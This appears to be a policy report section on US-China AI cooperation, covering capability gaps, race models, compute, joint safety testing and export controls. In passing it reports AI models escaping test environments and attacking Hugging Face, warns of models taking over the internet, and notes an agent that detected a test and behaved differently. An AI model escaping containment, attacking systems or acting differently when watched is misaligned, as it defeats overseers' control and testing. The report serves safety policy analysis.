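Two sides with similar AI capabilities have more to offer each other. If both have advanced models, each may have seen failures that the other has not. They also face the same dangers, since both OpenAI's models and Kimi K3 have escaped their test environments. Each side can open a model to testers in return for access to a comparable one, whereas a follower far behind can offer little that the leader wants.

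The argument that a larger gap helps cooperation starts from the leader's fear of being overtaken. A leader two years ahead could delay a model for six months of safety work and still be ahead, but a leader with a four-month lead could not. A small gap also makes cheating more dangerous, because a state that is barely ahead has less time to detect and respond to a rival that secretly continues forbidden development while appearing to comply.

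The follower has the opposite worry, that a deal will keep it permanently behind. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on such terms, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also strengthen the suspicion that the deal is meant to hold China back.

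Whether an agreement preserves the leader's advantage depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some index, the follower's scores 92, and both gain 14 points a year. If they agree on a ceiling of 114, the leader reaches it after 12 months and the follower draws level after about 19. If they agree instead to halve their speed, the gap stays at 8 points for as long as the agreement lasts, and the follower's lag doubles from about 7 months to about 14. A follower should therefore prefer a ceiling, and a leader that wants to stay ahead should prefer a speed limit. Proposal C, the verified limit on training, caps computation, so the follower can catch up on that measure, although the leader may still get more out of each chip.

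### What each side knows about the other

Knowing the size of the gap can change how states behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) examines this with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A parameter, e, measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

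Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has reason to do so only if it prefers the result to letting the leader win, an outcome it values at (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore choose safety of up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 reduces the chance to 40%, as does halving the enmity while keeping the lead at 0.3.

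More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%. This knowledge reduces the risk only when the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the teams discover that they are close and cut safety to win.

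This result assumes that the side with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), where luck also affects who wins. The effect of information about capabilities then depends on how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. If a small lead nearly guarantees a win, learning that a rival is close encourages both sides to take risks. If luck matters more, they gain less by cutting safety, and openness about capabilities can reduce the danger.

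These models support caution about announcing that a race is close, but they are a weak argument against verification. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn each other's strength and have no way to make a binding agreement. An inspector under Proposal C would mainly report whether the other side is keeping its promise, and that information makes restraint less risky. In practice, though, inspections may also reveal each side's strength.

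### Keeping a lead while seeking cooperation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the United States should use its lead to slow down, because AI is increasingly building its own successors and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposes that companies first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

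*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei expects that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the last step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

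Amodei believes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of four to nine months is too short to provide that time. The United States would first have to widen the lead, which is one purpose of export controls, or persuade China to slow down too. The controls would make China harder to persuade if it regards them as an attempt to keep it behind.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop alone, but asks what kind of lead is meant, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a report that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, which responds to an earlier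 Amodei essay, calls this the "security dilemma", in which one state takes a step for its own defence and another sees it as aggression. Anthropic had argued in May for a commanding American lead by 2028, but ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* expresses doubt that the contest will be decided so soon.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the broadest case against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. It identifies four assumptions behind the view that a state should race: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, national security depends on who gets it, and some other state is racing or will race.

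On those assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this leaves out most of the danger of racing. The winner also suffers if its AI escapes control, or if a rival starts a war to prevent its victory. If this danger subtracts, say, 1.5 from every outcome in which either state races, a state that races alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. If its rival races, it still does better by racing too, getting 0.5 instead of −1.5. The dilemma becomes a problem of trust, in which each state wants to hold back if it can be confident that the other will. In this example, that happens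 once the added danger subtracts more than 1, the original difference between the values of racing alone and joint restraint.

Whether racing makes sense therefore depends on how dangerous it is and how likely the rival is to race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that AGI would bring complete domination, and they argue that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. When they wrote, they did not think an AGI race had begun, but that view is harder to defend after a year in which American laboratories reported that AI was helping to build its successors.

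The two sides differ less than their titles suggest. Amodei wants the leader to slow down and talk to its rival, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence may have a place. But they say racing involves both refusing to slow down and trying to slow competitors, and Amodei still supports slowing competitors. Whether his approach can work depends on China's willingness to discuss safety with a country that is restricting its chips. The incident channel agreed in September shows that China is willing, at least for the least demanding form of cooperation.

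### The gap that matters for each proposal

For Proposal A, the incident channel, the overall capability gap hardly matters. Both countries have models that can break into other people's computers, so both have something to report. Each government's ability to detect and understand an incident at home matters more. The leading country may still hesitate to report what an unreleased model did, because the report would reveal what that model can do.

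Proposal B depends on the gap in the capability being tested. Kimi K3 was close to the American models in coding but far behind in hacking, so the Chinese side would learn more from a joint hacking test of an American model than the Americans would learn from a test of Kimi K3. The partners could begin with a model whose weights are already public. Each side could then run it on its own computers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and would need to protect only its methods and results.

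Proposal C depends on catch-up time and unreleased models, which are the hardest things to measure. An overall index is a poor guide because a government needs to know how quickly a cheating rival could gain an advantage that the government could not counter. That speed also depends on the rival's chips and on how much its AI speeds up further research.

### Signs of a misjudged gap

The clearest sign that the capability gap has been misjudged is a surprise. In spring 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that the US lead was 6 to 12 months, and then Kimi K3 "reset the AI race overnight", in the words of Axios. In July, a reader of the coding rankings could have made a second mistake by concluding that the lead had vanished in every field.

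Governments can also misjudge the gap even when no new model has been released. If a follower rejects terms that should suit a country in its position, it may be stronger than the leader thinks, or may expect to be soon. A supposed leader that keeps asking for details of the other side's methods may be less confident than its public statements suggest. Neither sign is conclusive, because either government may be bargaining or bluffing.

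A leader that overestimates its margin may promise restraint and abandon it after the next foreign release, while one that underestimates its margin may refuse an agreement it could safely have accepted. A planner can guard against both errors by checking whether a proposal is acceptable at both ends of the estimated range. If a six-month delay is acceptable with a nine-month lead but not with a four-month one, the delay should be shorter, or the agreement should state what happens when new tests change the estimate.

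## Providing the compute, model access and data that joint work needs

A joint test needs chips to run the model, access to the model, questions to put to it, and trained people to run the test and grade the answers. A partner that brings none of these can still give advice, but it has to take the other side's results on trust. Chips are rarely the obstacle to tests between the United States and China, because a test uses so few of them. Model access and good test questions are harder to obtain. For smaller countries, chips are often a problem too.

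### Who has the compute

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips have gone. The table compares its October 2026 estimate with those from two older methods.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | About 10% |
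| Performance of AI chip clusters (Epoch AI, May 2025) | About 75% | 15% |
| Public cloud sites with AI chips (Oxford researchers) | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 |

China's share is lower in the newer estimate than in Epoch AI's count of clusters, but the two measure different things, so the difference does not show that its share fell.

The Oxford figures come from a team that studies which countries host AI hardware. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, explains that governments have begun to treat this hardware as a strategic resource. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the team's count of 33 host countries, only 24 of which have hardware suited to training. Brazil is the only host in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. A planner can use this count to find possible sites, but not to compare national strength, because a small site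 counts as much as a huge one. For example, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's total is also uncertain because many of its chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because of this smuggling, a Chinese laboratory may be reluctant to tell an American partner which chips it would use for a joint test.

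Most of this compute belongs to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. A government that offers a partner computing time will usually have to rent it or persuade a company to donate it.

### What the safety institutes can contribute

The institutes' staff matter as much as their computers. The 70 names on the contributor list for the international network's most recent joint test, in July 2025, give a rough idea of how many people each institute can spare. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out from the order of the names in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that 14 came from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from Britain, 9 from Canada, 7 from South Korea, 6 from France, 4 each from Kenya and the European Union, and 3 from Japan. Some of these people probably gave the project only a few days,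 so the numbers do not measure the size of the institutes.

Adan and colleagues also recorded each institute's role in the network's three published joint tests. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three and ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the July 2025 test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. According to the public record, Kenya has a permanent testing team with a multi-year mandate, but no computers of its own for testing.

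Money does not fully explain who runs the models, since Canada has no recorded model runs in any of the three tests either. The documents do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose this role. Adan and colleagues argue that, either way, an institute that only writes tasks or grades answers cannot decide on its own to repeat a test or try another model.

### Five ways to fill a shortage

A partner that lacks chips or model access can get them in several ways, and the choice affects how much capability it gains.

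| Arrangement | Main cost | What the weaker partner can do | What capability it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Chip time, paid for by the donor | Run and repeat its own tests until the credits end | Computing power for almost any purpose, including training |
| Structured access | Secure servers and the developer's staff time | Test a model that it could not obtain otherwise | The model's answers, which it could use as training data |
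| Cluster in a third country | Chips, guards and an operator both sides trust | Run tests on equal terms with the other side | Computing power, unless the operator restricts its use |
| Work at the host's site | Travel, vetting and supervision | Write tasks and study results, but not repeat the test alone | Knowledge of the host's methods, but no hardware |
| Jointly owned laboratory | Buildings, chips and staff for years | Share in deciding what to study and how | Skills, methods and any model that the laboratory trains |

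**Cloud credits** are easy to set up but hard to rely on. Adan and colleagues examined the programmes that African researchers had used and found none that renewed automatically. IrokoBench, a test of models in 17 African languages, combined support from five short-term sources. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish, so a tester might hesitate to criticise the donor's model.

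Recipients can also use credits for work other than testing, such as training models. The South African company Lelapa AI trained a small language model on eight advanced chips that Microsoft provided free for that purpose. A government giving credits to a rival would have to prevent such use. It could instead run the rival's test jobs itself and return only the results.

**Structured access**, in its simplest form, lets a tester send questions to a model and receive answers. A tester with more access can turn off the public version's safeguards, read the model's full reasoning, or examine the calculations inside it. Adan and colleagues cite a standard for independent testing under which testers need at least open-ended queries and preferably access to the internals. More access makes the test more informative but also gives the partner more to copy.

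Testers also have secrets to protect, because a developer that hosts the model can normally read every question and could train its next model to answer them well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods don't protect these secrets well enough. This is a serious obstacle between rivals. The American side would worry about Chinese testers copying the model's answers, and the Chinese side would worry about revealing what it knows how to test for. They can address the first worry by limiting queries, but the second requires a server that neither side can inspect alone.

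**A cluster in a third country** is not necessarily neutral, because its location does not settle who controls it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building one locally does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company runs it. Foreign operators are common. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies operate 87 AI sites worldwide, far more than the 26 on American soil. If the United States and China rented computers in Singapore, they would need to ask who employs the administrators, who can update the software and whose courts can demand the data.

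**Work at the host's site** suits allies and can include use of the host's national computers. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the British institute agreed to share its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a national computing facility, with its Canadian counterpart for joint research. Visitors from a rival country would need closer supervision. Once home, they would also have no way to check what they had seen, so their government might not believe an unwelcome result.

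Small projects can do without any of these arrangements. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours of chip time for a speech recognition study, which would cost about $60 at $3 per chip-hour. A government should therefore estimate how much compute a project needs before negotiating over a shared cluster.

### Should the United States and China build a laboratory together?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) says a joint project to develop frontier AI would be "neither feasible nor desirable" for the United States and China. Supporters of international AI projects often cite CERN, where European states pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Belfield accepts that frontier AI has similar costs. He thought that by 2030 a training run might use 10<sup>29</sup>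 calculations and require tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's total at 17.1 million.

But Belfield sees a serious difference between frontier AI, which has major military uses, and CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, which are mainly scientific. He also considers the risk of espionage and model theft very high. In a joint project, a government would be paying to develop something its rival could use against it, and giving the rival's staff a good chance to steal it.

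Belfield prefers a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. He ranks it above a purely private or national project on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

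Belfield's prediction that the allied project would be the least adversarial of the three is doubtful, because Chinese leaders could easily feel threatened by an alliance formed to keep a clear lead over China. He bases the prediction partly on the idea that such a lead would reduce the pressure to rush.

A joint laboratory does not have to train frontier models, which is the best reply to his rejection of a joint US-Chinese project. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the risk of cooperation depends on its subject, and point to the American-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment is a better precedent than the space station because it dealt directly with the most sensitive military technology of its day. The two sides could cooperate because they were developing ways to check weapons rather than the weapons themselves.

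A small laboratory for testing published models or developing verification equipment would similarly have no secret model to steal. The partners would still have to guard against backdoors and misuse of the computers, but they could keep the cluster small and inspect every job.

Belfield's argument against a joint project to build the most advanced AI is convincing, but so is the reply when the project is a modest laboratory. The partners may not need such a laboratory, though, because each side can test a model at home if its weights are public. A shared site makes most sense when both sides must examine the same physical object, such as a device for monitoring chips.

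### What governments have learned from testing together

The best evidence on what joint testing requires comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. China is not a member.

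The American and British institutes had already tested some models together before release. Their test of OpenAI's o1 showed a drawback of early access. NIST reports that the version they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but NIST warned that a better-adjusted version might do better on many of the tests.

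The network's own tests mainly examined methods. By October 2026 it had published three.

| | November 2024 pilot | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, Britain and Singapore, with input from others | Nine members, with American input on hacking results | Nine members, without the United States |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models in the safety tests and two in the hacking tests |
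| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, plus hacking tests | 156 safety tasks per language and 119 hacking challenges |
| Runs | Two benchmarks run by all three institutes, one by the United States alone | One per language, with extra runs in English and Japanese | One for each safety task, ten for each hacking challenge |
| Main result | 94.8% to 96.4% in school mathematics, after corrections | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of safety tasks passed |

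#### Settings

The pilot showed that competent testers can easily get different scores from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three institutes gave Meta's Llama model a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's institute first got 89.9%, while the American institute got 96.4%. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the institutes found that the gap arose because they had set different limits on answer length and their software extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

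On a reading test, the Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions. The model scored 82.7% in their test, compared with 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in Britain's. The scores differed without anyone having made a mistake, because the Americans were measuring what the model could do with careful prompting, while the others were closer to measuring what it did with simple instructions.

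Two rival governments could easily mistake such a difference for dishonesty. If an American laboratory found a Chinese model dangerous and a Chinese laboratory did not, each might suspect the other of bias even if the real cause was a limit on answer length. The three institutes could find the cause because they were willing to exchange code and complete records. Rivals should agree to do the same before they see any results.

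Settings do not always matter so much. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the hacking part of the July 2025 test, changing the instructions or removing one of the software tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one of the two models perform worse but not the other. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt hardly helped. Models released since then may make better use of a higher limit, so a new test should recheck this.

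#### Translation

In February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in those languages, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

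Some differences came from the questions rather than the models. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin, and native speakers had to make extensive corrections. One prompt about copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. The Canadian team judged the answers under Canadian law, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law.

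Translation became harder when the network tested agents, because the testers had to translate parts of the software tools too. Sometimes they translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. A model might then fail a safety task for a reason unrelated to safety. An American-Chinese test would need people who know both English and Chinese and can read code.

#### Grading

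The network used AI models as automatic graders and then had people check the grades. In the February 2025 test, the human and automatic grades differed for 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The automatic grader often credited the warning but missed the harmful information.

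Agents were harder to grade because the grader had to follow a series of actions. In July 2025, one of two automatic graders disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. In one task, an agent was asked to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the automatic graders classified the request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Chinese and American partners who relied on automatic grading might therefore get a misleading comparison between their languages.

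A model could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless request, or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the pass rates of 46% and 23% do not mean that the models behaved dangerously more than half the time. Each safety result also came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points represented only about three tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for each kind of situation.

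### Why test data are hard to share

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends not publishing test questions about weapons, because the questions can reveal how to make them. It recommends instead explaining how the testers created and checked the questions, possibly with a few invented examples. Reports on successful jailbreaks need similar care because attackers can use them as instructions.

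The Canadian AI Safety Institute describes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and members of the testing network, and developers, who may need details of a flaw to fix it. A rival government does not fit easily into any of these groups, because it is officially responsible for safety but may also want to use the flaw. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from allies in the network, share others and decide the rest case by case.

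Personal data are hard to share for a different reason. Testers learn most about privacy from realistic emails, bank records or medical files, but these may belong to people who never agreed to have them sent abroad. Even where the law allows such transfers, a government may not want a rival to hold its citizens' records.

One solution is to use invented data, as the network did in July 2025 when it used simulated tools to test whether agents would leak passwords and bank details. This protected real people, but some agents detected that the situation was artificial, and one said so while creating a false identity. A model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

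Another option is to send the model to the data. A hospital could run a model on its own records and return only the scores. Each site would need suitable computers and staff, and the developer would have to be willing to send the model there. This is easiest when the model's weights are public.

A test can also lose its value once people know the questions. If questions appear online, developers may include them in training data by accident or on purpose. Suppose a model would normally answer 60% of a 1,000-question test correctly, but its developer has trained it on 300 of the answers. It could get all 300 right and 60% of the other 700, which would raise its score to 72% without any general improvement.

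Testers sometimes put a unique phrase in published questions so that developers can find the questions and remove them from training data. This helps only if developers cooperate. The Canadian institute prefers to keep some questions private and compare a model's results on the private and published questions. It warns that testers may have to withhold a large share of the questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar questions for training.

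Each government in a joint test could write private questions as well as contribute to a common set. Neither could check in advance whether the other's private questions were fair. If the questions covered harmless subjects, the governments could reveal them after the test and never use them again. They would have to keep questions about weapons secret and accept that the other side would have less confidence in the results.

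### A resource list for Proposal B

For the United States and China, the most practical version of Proposal B, the joint test, uses a model with public weights. The two countries could test how safely it behaves as an agent in English and Chinese, and leave out weapons and hacking. The partners would need:

- **The same model:** identical weights, stored at the same numerical precision, with a written record of all settings.
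- **Chips:** eight H100-class chips on each side, or more if the model does not fit in their memory.
- **Test material:** 156 tasks, as in the July 2025 test, plus simulated tools, translations and a small private set from each side.
- **People:** engineers, translators, graders in both languages and security staff.
- **A place to exchange results:** a separate computer system with no connection to either institute's other work.

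If each side ran every task five times in each language, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it would use at most 3.9 billion tokens (156 tasks × 2 languages × 5 attempts × 2.5 million tokens). In the network's hacking tests, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Those tests also allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which should be generous for simpler tasks.

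A model performs roughly two calculations per token for each parameter (learned number) it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters per token, the test requires 7.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at best, but a tenth of that is a cautious assumption for this kind of work. At that rate, the test would take about 2,170 chip-hours on each side, or 11 days on eight chips.

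The pilot's corrections suggest allowing for two complete repeats. That would bring the total for both sides to about 13,000 chip-hours, or $39,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A model with four times as many parameters would raise the cost to about $156,000, which either government could easily afford.

Labor would cost more. The hours in the next table are illustrative assumptions and are totals for both sides. They include grading one complete set of results from each side, 3,120 records in all.

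| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and agreeing on tasks | 156 tasks, 4 hours each | 624 |
| Translating and checking | 156 tasks and 132 tools, 1 hour each | 288 |
| Setting up, running and correcting the test | 4 engineers for 6 weeks | 960 |
| Grading | 3,120 records, 2 readers, 10 minutes each | 1,040 |
| Settling disagreements | A fifth of the records, 2 readers, 10 minutes each | 208 |
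| Planning, security and reporting | 8 people for 4 weeks | 1,280 |
| **Total** | | **4,400** |

This is a little over two years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour it would cost $440,000, about 11 times as much as the compute. The partners could save most of the grading time by using an AI model to grade the records and checking only a sample, but the network's results suggest this would introduce many errors.

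The test would also be fairly imprecise. If the model passes half of the 156 tasks, the margin of error is up to about 8 percentage points in either direction. Running the same tasks more times would not correct for a narrow choice of tasks. To halve the margin, the partners would need about four times as many tasks, which would also increase most of the work of writing, translating and grading.

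Before paying for compute, model access and data, the partners should decide which result would change what either government does. The French institute recommends starting from that decision and running light tests before deeper ones, according to UK AISI's summary of its advice. The partners could begin with 20 harmless tasks and compare their scores. If the scores differ, they can look for the cause in the settings, translations or chips while little is at stake.

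If the model were closed, the developer would have to provide servers, staff and permission, and the testers would have to trust that it had given them the right version. The compute would still be cheap, but neither government could replace the developer if it withdrew.

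## Checking what the law allows to cross the border

A joint test may be cheap enough for either government and still be illegal. That depends less on the size of the project than on what exactly each side hands over. A planner can work it out by asking six questions:

1. **What would cross the border?** It may be a chip, software, model weights, know-how, data or remote access to a computer. Most projects involve several of these, and each needs its own answer.
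2. **Who receives it?** The law looks at the organisation, its parent company and sometimes the citizenship of the people in the room.
3. **What will they use it for?** An item that is harmless in a university may need a licence if it goes to an intelligence service.
4. **Does an exemption apply?** Published work can usually go anywhere.
5. **If not, can the exporter get a licence?** Some applications face a "presumption of denial", which means that officials normally refuse them.
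6. **Does anything besides export law stand in the way?** Data law, state secrets, competition law and a developer's own terms can all stop a project.

Each country's law governs what leaves it, so the partners have to go through the list once in each direction.

### What counts as an export in American law

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The regulations count some conversations as exports. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

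The regulations include a control list of items that need a licence for some destinations. Anything not on the list can usually go to an ordinary Chinese university without one. Most software for testing AI models is probably not on the list, but some hacking tools are, including software made to deliver or control programs that break into computers. The list exempts know-how that people exchange while responding to a cyber incident, if the recipient is responsible for dealing with the incident. This helps Proposal A, the incident channel, because an American company could pass on details that might need a licence in another setting.

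Two exemptions put much of AI safety research outside the regulations. One covers published work, such as a paper, a talk at an open conference or code on a public website. The other covers fundamental research, where scientists ordinarily publish the results and have not agreed to keep them secret. A university team that intends to publish can therefore discuss unfinished results with Chinese co-authors. But this second exemption does not cover controlled material that goes into the research. If a company lends the team a controlled tool in confidence, the team can't pass it on just because the resulting paper will be public.

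The recipient matters most if it is on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations for which exporters need a licence, often even for items that are not on the control list. The United States added Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek in 2019, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. The academy had helped to host the IDAIS scientists in Beijing in 2024 and is one of the Chinese institutions with the most experience of safety dialogue. An American laboratory would need a licence to give it an unpublished tool, but could still discuss published work with it. CAISI did not need a licence to test Z.ai's model, because downloading a foreign company's public weights is not an export.

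Sanctions are stricter than the Entity List. The Treasury bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the people and companies it has sanctioned. In January 2025, Washington linked one of these companies, the Beijing cybersecurity firm Integrity Technology Group, to hacking. A planner who invites Chinese hacking specialists should check both lists.

Universities may avoid cross-border projects that the law allows. In August 2026 the US Defense Department told 30 universities to audit their work with institutions on the department's own list, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen. Such an audit gives a university a reason to turn down even a project that needs no licence.

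### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced an export control on model weights. It covered only closed models and, according to the law firm King & Spalding, excluded those trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It also applied to weights produced abroad with advanced chips based on American technology.

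In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

An American developer would therefore no longer have to consider that entry before giving the British institute a copy of its weights. Sending weights to China would still raise questions about who would receive them and how they would be used. Commercial secrecy is a stronger barrier in any case, because a company that gave away its weights would be giving away its product. The repeal makes little difference to a joint test between rivals (Proposal B), because structured access leaves the weights where they are.

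### Buying chips and renting them

The best American chips that China can buy under licence are Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. The change applies to chips that are under a limit on memory speed and score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800 and Nvidia's newer B200 about 36,000.

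A seller must show that its exports will not delay American customers' orders. It can ship at most half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The law firm Pillsbury says the president had announced such sales in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government.

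Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that the regulations did not cover selling computing power over the internet.

The Commerce Department largely ended this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on 16 November and effective three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later, and one that already had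 them has until 17 February 2027 to get one. Officials will consider applications case by case.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 757 H200s. Each chip has a top speed of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, 757 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so they are of little use for training a frontier model. The eight chips that each side needs for the sample joint test are about 1% of the threshold, but other Chinese customers may already have brought a data centre close to it. Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centres count together, so a planner should ask the operator about all its sites.

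The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

This makes it harder to build a neutral cluster in a third country. If the United States and China wanted to test models together in Singapore, an American-owned data centre could import new chips without this licence, but a Singaporean-owned one would need US permission. A Chinese-owned one would be even less likely to get permission, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese institute might therefore get H200s more easily in Beijing than in Singapore, which gives each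 side another reason to run the test at home.

### China's draft controls

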